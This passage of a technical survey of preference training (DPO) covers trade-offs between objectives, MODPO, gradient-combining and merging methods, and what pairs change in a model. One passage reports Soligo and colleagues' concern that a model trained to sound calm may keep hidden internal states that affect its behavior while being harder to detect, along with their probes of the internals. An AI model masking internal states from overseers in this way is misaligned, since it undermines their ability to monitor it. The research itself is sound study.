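|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 8.5% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 3% | 60% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 7% | 24% | 14% |

They then trained Qwen3 8B on five mixtures. A different judge compared each trained model's replies with the untrained model's, one axis at a time. The table shows the win rates.

| Confrontations among rejected responses | Goal persistence | Attunement |
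|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 100% (three runs) | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Each of the first four rows comes from a single run, with a 95% interval of about ±0.08, so the differences between neighboring rows mean little. It is clearer overall that rejecting confrontation made the counselor more attuned and less persistent, and that rejecting capitulation changed almost nothing.

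In one exchange, the trained counselor is less willing to challenge the client than the untrained model. The client says that they have five or six beers, but over a whole evening. The untrained model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. The trained model calls it a good point and agrees that how the client drinks matters more than the total. Across the test set, the share of replies with phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31% to 22% after training.

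The loss of persistence also appeared in the other two models. Rejecting confrontation gave persistence win rates of 0.39 for Qwen2.5 and 0.38 for Llama, and persistence was below parity in all nine runs. The gain in attunement was less consistent, at 0.51 for Qwen2.5 and 0.55 for Llama. Qwen2.5 had the most room to improve because it confronted clients most often, but it gained nothing measurable, so training against a common failure evidently doesn't guarantee a benefit.

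### Where the cost comes from

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to optimizing against confrontation, since the phrases that push a client also keep the conversation on the subject of change. The chosen responses may also contribute. SFT on those responses alone reduced the win rate for persistence to 0.35, lower than any DPO run in the table.

The untrained Qwen3 averaged 2.92 out of 3 for persistence when it always chose its most probable token, so almost any set of gentle replies would score lower. Confrontational replies score at least 2 by definition. If the chosen responses are on average less persistent than the confrontations, DPO will train the model to be less persistent, just as the engagement pairs above train it to write longer replies. The same chosen responses are more persistent than capitulations, which would explain why that set did no harm. The paper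 prints one confrontation pair, in which both replies score 3 for persistence, but no average for the set, so this explanation is a guess.

A very small beta probably worsens the trade-off between persistence and attunement, but the paper's claim that the trade-off grows steadily as beta falls is less certain. With the same random seed, betas of 0.5 and 0.3 gave identical win rates, 0.38 for persistence and 0.61 for attunement. Only the run with a beta of 0.05 differed, at 0.26 and 0.73, and one run isn't enough to tell how gradually the trade-off worsens.

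In the pilot with scripted failures, the policy learned to rank about 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its win rates stayed near parity, at 0.48 for persistence and 0.54 for attunement when the scripts were confrontational. Training made only one pass through the data, at half the learning rate used later.

Adding one sentence to the prompt worked better than DPO. The sentence told the untrained Qwen3 to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. Attunement rose to 0.81, and persistence was 0.45, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.53 that includes parity. DPO against confrontation reached 0.61 on attunement and 0.40 on persistence. The researchers didn't try the prompt on the other two models or combine it with DPO, but the result is a good reason to run the prompt-only baseline first.

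All these results depend on a judge whose main criterion, persistence, was hard for people to score. Three people with two years of counseling training each rated 96 replies. Their average kappa, weighted so that near misses count as partial agreement, was 0.42 for attunement and 0.13 for persistence. One of them tended to score pushy replies as persistent, which the criterion warns against. When they compared replies directly, the majority agreed with the judge on 76% of the persistence verdicts that weren't ties and on 71% of the attunement verdicts. The judge therefore seems to measure something that people recognize, but the study's most consistent finding is about persistence, where the raters agreed least.

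### Whether penalizing both failures helps

In the paper's own test, training against both failures at once with a 50% mixture did not avoid the trade-off. The mixture's win rates were 0.42 and 0.58, no better overall than the 0.46 and 0.57 that a point halfway between the two pure sets would have. The paper still concludes that this approach is the natural way to avoid the trade-off.

A likely reason is that Qwen3 capitulated in only 8.5% of its replies before training, so half the rejected responses showed a failure that was already uncommon. The mixture may have acted like a weaker form of training against confrontation. The capitulation sets for the other two models had only 20 and 47 pairs, so their results are weak evidence about whether a larger set could help.

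Penalizing both failures might work better for a model that often commits both, or with rejected responses that show the faults training has started to cause. The trained counselor's new fault was a mild concession, such as agreeing that the total amount of beer matters less, whereas the scripted capitulations dropped the subject of change entirely. A developer could sample replies from the trained model, find the new concessions and use them as rejected responses in a second round. If the coach starts to omit its closing question after training for conciseness, its own short, flat replies would be the right rejected responses. None of the experiments here tested a second round.

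### Measuring conflict between criteria

Many preference datasets label each objective (a quality to optimize) separately. A pair of responses conflicts if two objectives favor different responses. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, conflicted between helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer, a dataset of rated general answers, the rate rose from 12% with three objectives to 18% with five.

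Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, asked whether this rate predicts the outcome of training. Before training, they also computed a second measure, the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the starting model's own replies. They then trained models at several weights between helpfulness and another objective, using MODPO, which is explained later in this section.

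| Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | 23% | −0.16 | One |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction following, truthfulness | 16–19% | 0.81–0.88 | None |

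The two rows on length use the same ratings in opposite directions. When annotators rated two answers differently on both helpfulness and length, they found the wordier one more helpful 77% of the time. Training for shorter answers produced a clear trade-off: low weights gave more concise answers, and high weights gave more helpful ones. Adding a conciseness objective to an existing dataset of general answers may therefore make a model's answers less helpful.

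The measures failed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. High correlations suggested that both objectives would improve, but the second one got worse at every weight. The trained models' answers averaged up to about 970 words and were heavily repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with limits on repetition, the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15 and fitted the predictions much better. The limits changed both the length and content of the answers, so it isn't clear whether the answers had improved or the scoring model had just penalized repetition. Either way, a developer should read the answers before concluding that two criteria are incompatible.

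The coach's pairs would look almost free of conflict by this measure. Each rejected response fails one criterion and passes the other, so no pair has criteria that favor opposite sides. Pass and fail verdicts don't capture differences in length within the permitted range, so the audit's word counts are still necessary.

### What conflicting pairs cost

Li and colleagues tested whether conflicting pairs do harm by drawing training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They took the pairs from HelpSteer and BeaverTails and used two methods, MODPO and merging separately trained models. Results on both objectives got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, the merged models did little better than the model before preference training.

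For the sets with few conflicts, however, changing the weights between the objectives had less effect on the resulting models, so a developer had less scope to favor one objective strongly.

Li and colleagues explain the harm by saying that the two losses on a conflicting pair are opposites and pull the policy in opposite directions. A short calculation gives a more exact picture. Let z be the margin in favor of the response that the first objective prefers, and w that objective's weight. The combined loss is then

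```
loss = −w · log σ(z) − (1 − w) · log σ(−z)

smallest when σ(z) = w,  or  z = log( w / (1 − w) )
```

When two objectives conflict on a pair and have equal weights, the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best margin is 0.85, a compromise between the objectives. If both objectives agree on a pair, training can increase the margin without limit.

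The same calculation applies when a dataset combines opposite preferences from different people. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained two small, older models on such data. Margins rose for majority preferences but were negative and kept falling for minority ones. For the coach, this would happen if some judges favored a reply for its sympathetic opening and others rejected the same reply as padded. The group that had judged more pairs would prevail, so it is better to settle the criterion first.

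Dropping conflicting pairs can also make results worse. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on each of three datasets. In each of six rounds, their method selected 300 labels, each giving one objective's preference on one pair of responses. Excluding conflicting pairs from the selection lowered the average reward in all nine settings, though most of the differences on two of the datasets were small.

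Their explanation starts from the size of each update, which depends on the gap between the policy's preference and the objective's. Suppose one objective favors response A with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. Whatever probability the policy assigns, it must differ from one of them by at least 0.35. If both objectives favored A with probability 0.9, the policy could match both, and the pair would then produce no further updates.

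This argument shows that a conflicting pair keeps changing the policy, but not that the changes improve it. The gains in reward are better evidence, although the same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results. Vu and colleagues also selected the pairs expected to be most informative and used a training rule designed for conflicts, whereas Li and colleagues changed the share of conflicts in fixed datasets. The two findings are therefore compatible. A large share of conflicting pairs can harm ordinary training, but discarding them all loses information about where the compromise should lie.

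### Chosen responses that win on every criterion

Another remedy is to replace the chosen response. If response A is more helpful and response B is safer, Li and colleagues look for a third response that is more helpful and safer than both. They then make two pairs, with the new response chosen over A in one and over B in the other, so neither pair has conflicting objectives.

They produce these responses automatically in a method called SIPO:

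1. Train one model with DPO for each objective.
2. Combine the models' predictions in various proportions to generate new responses.
3. Have the combined models criticize each response from the point of view of every objective, then revise it.
4. Keep a revised response only if the trained models' own rewards rank it above both originals on every objective and on several weighted mixtures.
5. Run DPO again on the new pairs, with an added likelihood term.

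On BeaverTails, this raised the helpfulness reward by an average of 2.1 points and the harmlessness reward by 3.0. The method depends on rewards from the models it is training, so errors in those models can let a poor response through.

The coach's developer can follow the same rule without implementing the full method. A chosen response that passes both criteria is already more engaging than the flat reply and more concise than the padded one. Li and colleagues' stricter version of the rule would also require it to be no longer than the flat reply, which the developer can ensure by matching their lengths, as in the mixing calculation.

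### A margin term for the second objective

MODPO, short for multi-objective direct preference optimization, takes its pairs from one objective and adjusts the loss according to the other. Tsoi and Dönmez give the rule in this form, rewritten here with the usual margin:

```
z    = (1/w) · [ margin − (1 − w) · m ]
m    = r2(x, y_w) − r2(x, y_l)
loss = −log σ(z)
```

The score r2 comes from a reward model trained on the second objective, and m is the chosen response's r2 score minus the rejected response's. The weight on the first objective is w. At w = 1, the correction is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

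Suppose the pairs concern engagement, the second objective is brevity, and w is 0.7. If the chosen response scores 2 points worse on brevity than the rejected one, m is −2. The margin is zero at the first step, so z is 0.86 and the factor σ(−z) is 0.30. If the chosen response scores 2 points better, the factor is 0.70. The policy therefore learns more than twice as much at first from a pair when the more engaging response is also the shorter one than when it is the longer one.

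The table on conflict shows that MODPO improved helpfulness and correctness together at every weight, but no weight improved both helpfulness and concision when the training data included long answers. Tsoi and Dönmez used one random seed per model, so some of the borderline results could change in another run.

MODPO needs a separate reward model, and every weight requires a new training run. For the coach, a program could supply the second score. It could score closeness to 60 words instead of brevity, so a 20-word reply would also lose points. Tsoi and Dönmez didn't test this kind of score. The developer would also have to choose how many points a word is worth, and a poor choice could make the correction too small to matter or large enough to outweigh the other score.

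### Separate datasets and combined gradients

A developer can also keep one dataset per objective, compute a separate DPO gradient for each at every step, and combine the gradients into one update. The simplest method is to average them with fixed weights. Other methods are designed to find an update direction that improves every objective.

*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) uses the following rule, shown here for two objectives. The direction g1 is the update that would reduce the loss L1 fastest, and g2 is the same for L2.

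```
find c1, c2 ≥ 0 with c1 + c2 = 1 that minimize
      | c1 · g1 / L1  +  c2 · g2 / L2 |

update = c1 · g1 + c2 · g2
```

The shortest combination of the gradients gives more weight to an objective whose gradient is small compared with its remaining loss, because that objective probably has more room to improve. The number of pairs in a dataset no longer determines that dataset's influence.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), lets the developer set the weights and then corrects the weighted average. The method is called RACO:

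```
g0     = w1 · g1 + w2 · g2
update = g0 + c · |g0| · G / |G|
```

G is a mixture of g1 and g2 that leans toward the objective the weighted average serves worst. c limits the size of the correction. RACO also caps each objective's coefficient in G at the developer's weight for that objective. Without this cap, the correction could favor an objective the developer considers minor.

One can apply both rules to the study coach's first step, using the differences from the mixing calculation. For RACO, the weights are 0.7 for engagement and 0.3 for conciseness, and c is 0.4.

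| Rule | Engagement | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled pairs, 70:30 | 0.64 | −0.12 |
| RACO | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Pooled pairs, 70:30, lengths matched in the engagement pairs | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Both rules prevent the coach from becoming wordier but sacrifice some engagement. In this example, repairing the data does better than either rule on both qualities, because a gradient rule can only find the best compromise between the datasets it receives.

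The measured benefits of MGDA-Decoupled are small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small models on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare their answers with the dataset's best answers. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| One dataset, scores added together | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
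| Four datasets, equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Four datasets, MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

Training on the sum of the four scores hardly helped. Training on separate datasets with equal weights did better on three of the four objectives, and adding a special rule for handling conflicts between objectives gained at most another 0.7 points. The objectives in UltraFeedback mostly agree, so there were few conflicts to resolve. In a separate comparison of overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled gained 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

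RACO's main test involved more conflict. It used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with human preferences for quality and a rule that the shorter summary wins on conciseness. The two objectives conflicted in 60% of pairs. With unequal weights, training on a weighted sum of the losses generally improved the favored objective and harmed the other. On Qwen3 4B, RACO improved both objectives. On Llama 3.1 8B with a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only one of three methods to improve conciseness as well as quality.

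These results measure how the model ranks existing summaries. The researchers averaged σ(log π(winner) − log π(loser)) over 2,000 held-out pairs. When the two objectives conflict on a pair, the winner for quality is the loser for conciseness, so the two scores always add up to 1. An overall gain on both objectives can therefore come only from pairs where the better summary is also shorter. RACO may have ranked those pairs better than the weighted sum did, but this test doesn't show whether the summaries it writes are shorter or better. In other tests, the researchers scored newly written text, and RACO usually achieved better combinations of quality with faithfulness and of helpfulness with harmlessness.

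### Merging trained models

Merging postpones the choice of weights until after training. The developer trains one model for each quality from the same starting point, then averages their weights in the desired proportions. It is cheapest with adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged:

```
merged adapter = (1 − λ) · adapter 1  +  λ · adapter 2
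```

Trying another value of λ takes seconds. The developer could merge an engagement adapter and a conciseness adapter in five proportions and test each version of the coach on the same 200 validation conversations.

Tsoi and Dönmez checked how closely merging reproduces a model trained directly for a given compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained MODPO models at several weightings of the two qualities, then merged the two models nearest to each new target. For comparison, they used the single nearest model without merging. The table shows the average distance from the model trained directly for the target, on the scales of the two scoring models.

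| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of the models trained at six weights | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Merging the two nearest models | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging came much closer to the target scores on harmlessness and about equally close on helpfulness. But it missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin when the target weight was 0.9, so they recommend direct training when the exact behavior matters.

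Merging also doesn't remove side effects. After one small step of plain gradient descent, averaging an engagement model and a conciseness model equally gives the same 0.40 and 0.20 as training on an equal mix. If training on the engagement pairs makes replies longer, the merged model will also have this effect, in a weaker form. Merging is most useful for finding a good proportion, which the developer can then use in a final training run.

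### Separating the strategy from the wording

In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue against using one preference pair to train both what a reply does and how it is written. They worked on emotional support conversations, where a supporter uses strategies such as asking a question or reflecting a feeling. If a reply uses the right strategy but words it badly, rejecting it might also discourage the strategy.

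They split the task between two models. A planner reads the conversation and picks one of eight strategies, and a writer produces a reply that uses it. They trained each model with SFT and then DPO, using 21,370 pairs of strategies for the planners and 11,887 pairs of replies for the writers across two model families. The table compares this with a single model trained for both tasks. Strategy bias measures how strongly the model favors some strategies over others, so lower is better. A judge rated the other qualities from 1 to 5.

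| Model after DPO | Strategy bias | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, joint | 0.30 | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, separate | 0.22 | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, joint | 0.28 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate | 0.15 | 2.64 | 2.17 |

Separate training made the choice of strategy more balanced and the replies more empathetic. The judge rated these replies slightly less helpful, but three psychology experts who compared 100 Llama replies preferred the separately trained version on helpfulness as well.

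Other differences in the data could have contributed. The chosen replies came from people and averaged 125 characters, while the rejected ones came from the models and averaged 84. The writer may therefore have learned to produce longer replies, which could look more empathetic to a judge.

The explanation that rejected replies discourage the strategy they use is also open to doubt. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with a bad strategy in the rejected response reduced bias more than pairs with a good strategy in both. But if both responses name the same strategy before their text, the strategy name cancels in the margin, so there may have been nothing to learn about strategy from those pairs.

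For the coach, a planner could choose whether to ask a question, explain something or say goodbye, and a writer could keep the reply near 60 words. Then a student who is finished for the night wouldn't get another question just because the writer had learned to end with one. This design needs a second model call for every reply and a second set of preference pairs. It is probably worthwhile only if the coach often chooses the wrong kind of reply, because a planner wouldn't fix badly worded questions or padded explanations, which come from the writer.

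### An order to try for the study coach

The easiest steps also have some of the best evidence behind them. The developer can start with a prompt that states both criteria, then match the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in each engagement pair, and then train on equal numbers of engagement and conciseness pairs. Drawing half of every batch from each set keeps the proportions constant throughout the run.

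To choose among the saved versions, the developer should count the replies that pass both criteria. If 80% pass on engagement and 80% pass on conciseness, anywhere from 60% to 80% could pass both. Setting a minimum for each criterion before training also helps the developer avoid accepting whatever trade-off the best-looking version makes. For example, the developer could require at least 75% of replies to have 45 to 75 words.

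If one quality still falls, the next step is to read the replies that got worse and build pairs from them. MODPO and the gradient rules make more sense if the criteria still conflict after the developer has removed the accidental differences. For example, when students ask for a full explanation of photosynthesis, a reply near 60 words may have to leave out something useful. No training rule can remove that conflict, so the developer has to decide whether those students should get a longer answer.

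## What preference pairs can and cannot change

If the developer decides that students who ask for a full explanation should get a longer answer, the coach has to recognize such requests. There is less evidence that preference pairs can teach this kind of recognition than that they can teach a warm tone or the habit of closing with a question. Pairs have worked best for changing how a model says things, and less well for changing what it knows. Few experiments have tested them on conduct over several turns or on results such as whether a student learns.

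### Manner

In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), Yoon, Son and colleagues trained agents that book hotels and trains but can also chat. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TACT, their dataset of conversations that move between booking and chat, then ran DPO on 3,009 pairs. Each pair contained a reply from the fine-tuned model and one from GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better reply based on whether it made sense, was specific and interesting, and changed topic smoothly.

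The example pair they print looks much like one of the coach's engagement pairs. A user asks whether a hotel has free Wi-Fi. In both replies, the agent looks up the hotel and says yes, but it asks whether to book a room only in the chosen one.

Gemini then compared the models' replies with GPT-4o's, with ties allowed. The other rows measure how well the models handled the conversation.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
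|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4o, overall | 23.2% | 40.9% |
| Wins against GPT-4o, smooth changes of topic | 11.3% | 33.7% |
| Conversations with every request correctly identified | 80.9% | 80.0% |
| Successful switches between task and chat, per conversation | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Successful returns to the interrupted task or chat, per conversation | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The win rate for interestingness also more than doubled. Yoon and colleagues describe notable gains in switching too, but the last two rows hardly changed. DPO mostly improved the wording of a switch. In one conversation, a user who is booking a train remarks that they love seeing fields and little villages. Both models return to the task at this point, but the fine-tuned model replies by proposing a train at 05:09, while the DPO model first agrees with the remark, then says it is going back to the train options and recommends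 one.

The pairs may have contained little information about when to switch. In the printed example, both replies start with the same hotel lookup, so the lookup cancels out of the margin between them. If most pairs were like that, DPO provided no training signal to change which requests the model recognized.

Gemini both labeled the pairs and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences. Ten people also preferred the DPO model to GPT-4o in 70% of 77 conversations, but they didn't rate the pre-DPO model, so their ratings don't show how much DPO added. The gain recurred in two other models, whose overall win rates rose from 30.2% to 46.2% and from 33.6% to 42.6%.

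In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) produced a larger change with a far smaller dataset. They gave models impossible number puzzles and ordinary questions, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Gemma 3 27B often responded with apologies and self-criticism, and sometimes with complete breakdown. A judge scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and 35% of Gemma's replies scored 5 or more.

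To get calm replies, the researchers added reassuring sentences to the puzzle prompts, kept conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1 for frustration, and then deleted the added sentences. They paired 280 of these replies with Gemma's own frustrated replies to the same puzzles. One pass of DPO reduced the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on ordinary questions, although all the training pairs were about number puzzles. Scores on mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

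The pairs had several of the advantages described earlier. Gemma wrote both sides, the failure was common, and the chosen and rejected replies differed mainly in the quality the researchers wanted to change. The difference was often small, since two-thirds of the rejected replies scored only 3 and just 33 of the 280 scored 5 or more. One chosen reply that scored 0 includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." Training on mostly mild frustration was enough to remove severe frustration. This resembles the overshoot in the bold-section experiment, except that here the developers wanted the model to go as far as possible in one direction.

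SFT on 650 calm replies did not reduce frustration. The reassuring prompt lowered the average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2.0, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. In the counseling study, by contrast, adding one sentence to the prompt worked better than DPO. A developer can't predict whether a prompt or DPO will work better, and so has to test both. Pairs can also change a model's whole manner at once, as *Open Character Training* showed with its personas.

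### Whether more than expression changed

A model trained to sound calm might still have the internal activity that used to produce its outbursts. Soligo and colleagues considered this a safety concern because that activity could affect the model's behavior while being harder to detect. They ran two tests on the model's internals.

The first experiment restricted DPO training to some of the model's layers. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them, while training from layer 40 onward, roughly the last third of the model, had little effect. If DPO only changed the choice of words at the end of the computation, training those last layers should have been enough.

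In the second test, they converted the activations in each layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model's output layer does, and averaged the scores of about 1,200 emotion-related tokens. They ran the original and trained models on the same frustrated text, so the trained model's calmer writing couldn't explain any difference. Across 12 conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one.

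Together, these tests make it unlikely that DPO changed only the last step of word choice, but they are weaker evidence about emotional states. The second test measures how strongly the activations favor emotional words, so a model that had become less likely to write such words would score lower even if nothing else had changed. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for hidden emotions beyond the sentiment of the text.

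The trained model could also still produce the old behavior. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. This was better than the original Gemma but about the same as the base model before any chat training. The calm training replies came from conversations that were calm throughout, so the pairs never showed a recovery from frustration. A coach trained only on conversations that are going well may have the same weakness once it starts to lecture a student.

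*The Value Axis* (2026) also found internal changes after DPO. Researchers trained 50 models to prefer one word each and tracked an internal direction, which the researchers interpret as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track. In 44 of the 50 models, this direction ranked the preferred word highest more often after training than before, and the average increase was 15.2 percentage points.

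*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compared successive training stages of OLMo 2 32B. During the DPO stage, the model's choices came to follow an internal signal of valence (how good or bad something is) much more closely. The direction that carries this signal hardly changed after pretraining, so DPO apparently connected something the model already represented to its behavior. That would help explain why a few hundred pairs can be enough to change manner, which a pretrained model can already vary, and why facts are harder to change.

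### Knowledge and reasoning

The Bilibili Index report that compared human-written and self-written refusals also gives scores from before and after DPO. Li and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety, then tested the model on just over 300 prompts, with a maximum score of 3.

| Category | After SFT | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 | +0.124 |
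| Open-ended questions | 2.695 | 2.735 | +0.040 |
| Following instructions | 2.143 | 2.178 | +0.035 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 | +0.012 |
| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 | −0.095 |

Li and colleagues conclude that pairs help most where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't list the right answers. They mention length control as a success, without giving figures. They describe knowledge as essentially unchanged, although its fall is the second-largest change in the table. If each category had about 60 prompts, that fall is about six points in total, which could easily be chance. The gain in writing is only slightly larger. The pairs didn't target knowledge or mathematics, so the table shows what happens to them as a side effect.

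Preference pairs that target reasoning can improve it, as they did for Olmo 3 on coding problems. The model must already have had most of the ability to solve these problems, since DPO on complete answers can hardly create it from nothing. One can check more directly whether a model already had factual information.

*Style-Debiased DPO*, from September 2026, is the strongest case for using pairs to update facts. Its main test covers 8,819 facts that changed over time, such as who holds a position. The model has to give the new fact for the present and the old one for the earlier period. An obvious way to build the pairs is to choose a reference answer and reject the model's own answer. The researchers had to add several things before this worked:

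1. They first continued the model's pretraining on 19.7 million tokens about the old and new facts, including ten paraphrases of each statement.
2. A judge checked whether each rejected answer was actually wrong. In 85.2% of pairs it was right, and the two answers differed only in style.
3. They reversed those pairs, so that the model's own correct answer became the chosen one, and gave them less weight.
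4. They added a penalty if a correct answer became less likely than before training, and left the token that ends a response out of the loss. Without that omission, the model repeated itself endlessly.
5. They mixed in general preference pairs and limited the amount of training.

The weight in the third step makes the differences in style cancel. If p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, the reversed pairs get a weight of

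```
w = p / (1 − p) = 0.148 / 0.852 = 0.174

style push per 1,000 pairs:  148 · 1  −  852 · 0.174  =  0
```

The 148 ordinary pairs still push the model away from wrong answers. The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and it assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | New facts | Old facts | Overall |
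|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 89.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Continued pretraining, then plain DPO | 62.0% | 85.5% | 73.8% |
| Continued pretraining, then style-debiased DPO | 98.7% | 97.6% | 98.2% |

Continued pretraining accounted for 80 points of the improvement, and style-debiased DPO added another 10. Plain DPO on the same facts undid part of what the model had learned, because most of its pairs trained the model against correct answers. These results come from one run per method, but two models from other families showed the same pattern.

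In a second test, Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions from memory about 265 articles. Continued pretraining raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 56.2%, and style-debiased DPO raised it as high as 59.2%. The average gain over three runs was 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.75. At each of three learning rates, the best style-debiased result beat the best plain one by 1.5 to 3.8 points. The method therefore seems to help, though by less than in the first test.

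The researchers interpret the pairs as improving access to facts that the model has already stored. They also offer a theoretical reason why DPO can't store much itself. The best policy can differ from the reference model only by a limited amount:

```
KL( π* ‖ π_ref )  ≤  gain in reward / β
```

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The limit on it is too loose to settle whether the interpretation is right. With a reward gain of 3 and a beta of 0.1, the limit is 30, but a KL of only about 14 is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain. The results support the interpretation better than this limit does, and training on the pairs without continued pretraining would test it more directly.

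If the coach gets photosynthesis wrong, the developer should put the relevant textbook page in the prompt rather than train the coach on thousands of pairs that prefer a textbook's sentence to its own answer. Many of the coach's answers in those pairs would be right, so it would mainly learn to sound like a textbook. Using the prompt is easier and also makes the facts easy to correct later.

### DPO as one fixed direction

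Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that preference training makes models "learn to behave, not to believe". In their account, DPO acts much like adding the same vector to the model's internal activations in every conversation. Researchers already use such vectors, called steering vectors, to change a model's behavior without training.

The argument starts at the model's last layer. For a conversation x, the model produces a list of numbers h(x), its final hidden state. Each token y in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers e(y), and the model scores the token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When one compares two possible next tokens, the term that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels:

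```
log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)  =  h(x) · v,     v = e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)
```

The fastest way to favor the chosen token is to move h(x) in the direction v, which doesn't depend on the conversation. If the directions from different pairs are similar enough, training has roughly this effect:

```
h_DPO(x)  ≈  h_0(x) + α · d
```

Here h_0(x) is the hidden state before training, d is the shared direction and α is the distance moved. In one of the coach's engagement pairs, the first words that differ between the replies might be "Which" and "Repeat", and in another, "What" and "Good". The two pairs give different directions, but both point from the start of a statement toward the start of a question.

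A constant push toward short replies would also shorten replies to students who need long ones. Suppose the untrained coach writes long replies in 62% of ordinary conversations and in 95% of those where the student asks for a full explanation. If a single token decided between long and short, a fixed vector would change the log-odds of a long reply by the same amount everywhere. Reducing long replies from 62% to 20% in ordinary conversations would therefore also reduce them from 95% to 74% where students need them. The coach would distinguish the two situations only as well as it did before. Adding pairs that choose long replies for these students would just weaken the push, because one vector can't make replies shorter in some conversations and longer in others.

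The overshoot on bold sections and the EULER tutor's persistent questions look like effects of a constant push, but neither dataset contained much that would teach the model when to stop.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) sets out the limits of the derivation. The equation is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ, and it doesn't imply a shared direction when the tokens vary from pair to pair. The shared direction depends on a further approximation that treats the effect of training as small and linear. A real DPO run also changes weights throughout the model. Even a fixed vector added in a middle layer can have different effects in different conversations, because later layers combine it with their other inputs.

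Their own experiment is evidence that DPO can learn effects that depend on context. They used the DPO loss to train small adapters in the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The training pairs covered many concepts, and the model received the desired concept with each instruction. A single set of adapters also worked for concepts absent from training. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can follow an instruction while expressing a given concept, all six models scored higher with the adapters than with prompting alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 1.55 and 1.32.

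Jafari and colleagues also compared the adapters' effects with those of ordinary steering vectors on 150 concepts. The effects were most similar for broad changes, such as the language or format of a reply, and less similar for how a reply develops its subject or frames an argument. The researchers point out that low similarity to one vector doesn't rule out that another fixed vector could match the adapter. They also trained the adapters to respond to a stated concept, whereas the coach would have to infer from the conversation that a student wants a long answer.

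The fixed-direction account is therefore a reasonable approximation for pairs that always favor the same feature, but that doesn't mean DPO can't learn an exception when the data contain one. The coach's developer can easily test this by adding pairs in which the student asks for a full explanation, the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one has 60. If replies get longer in those conversations and stay near 60 words elsewhere, the coach has learned more than a fixed direction. If replies get longer everywhere, an instruction in the prompt or a separate planner is a better way to handle the exception.

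### Conduct over several turns

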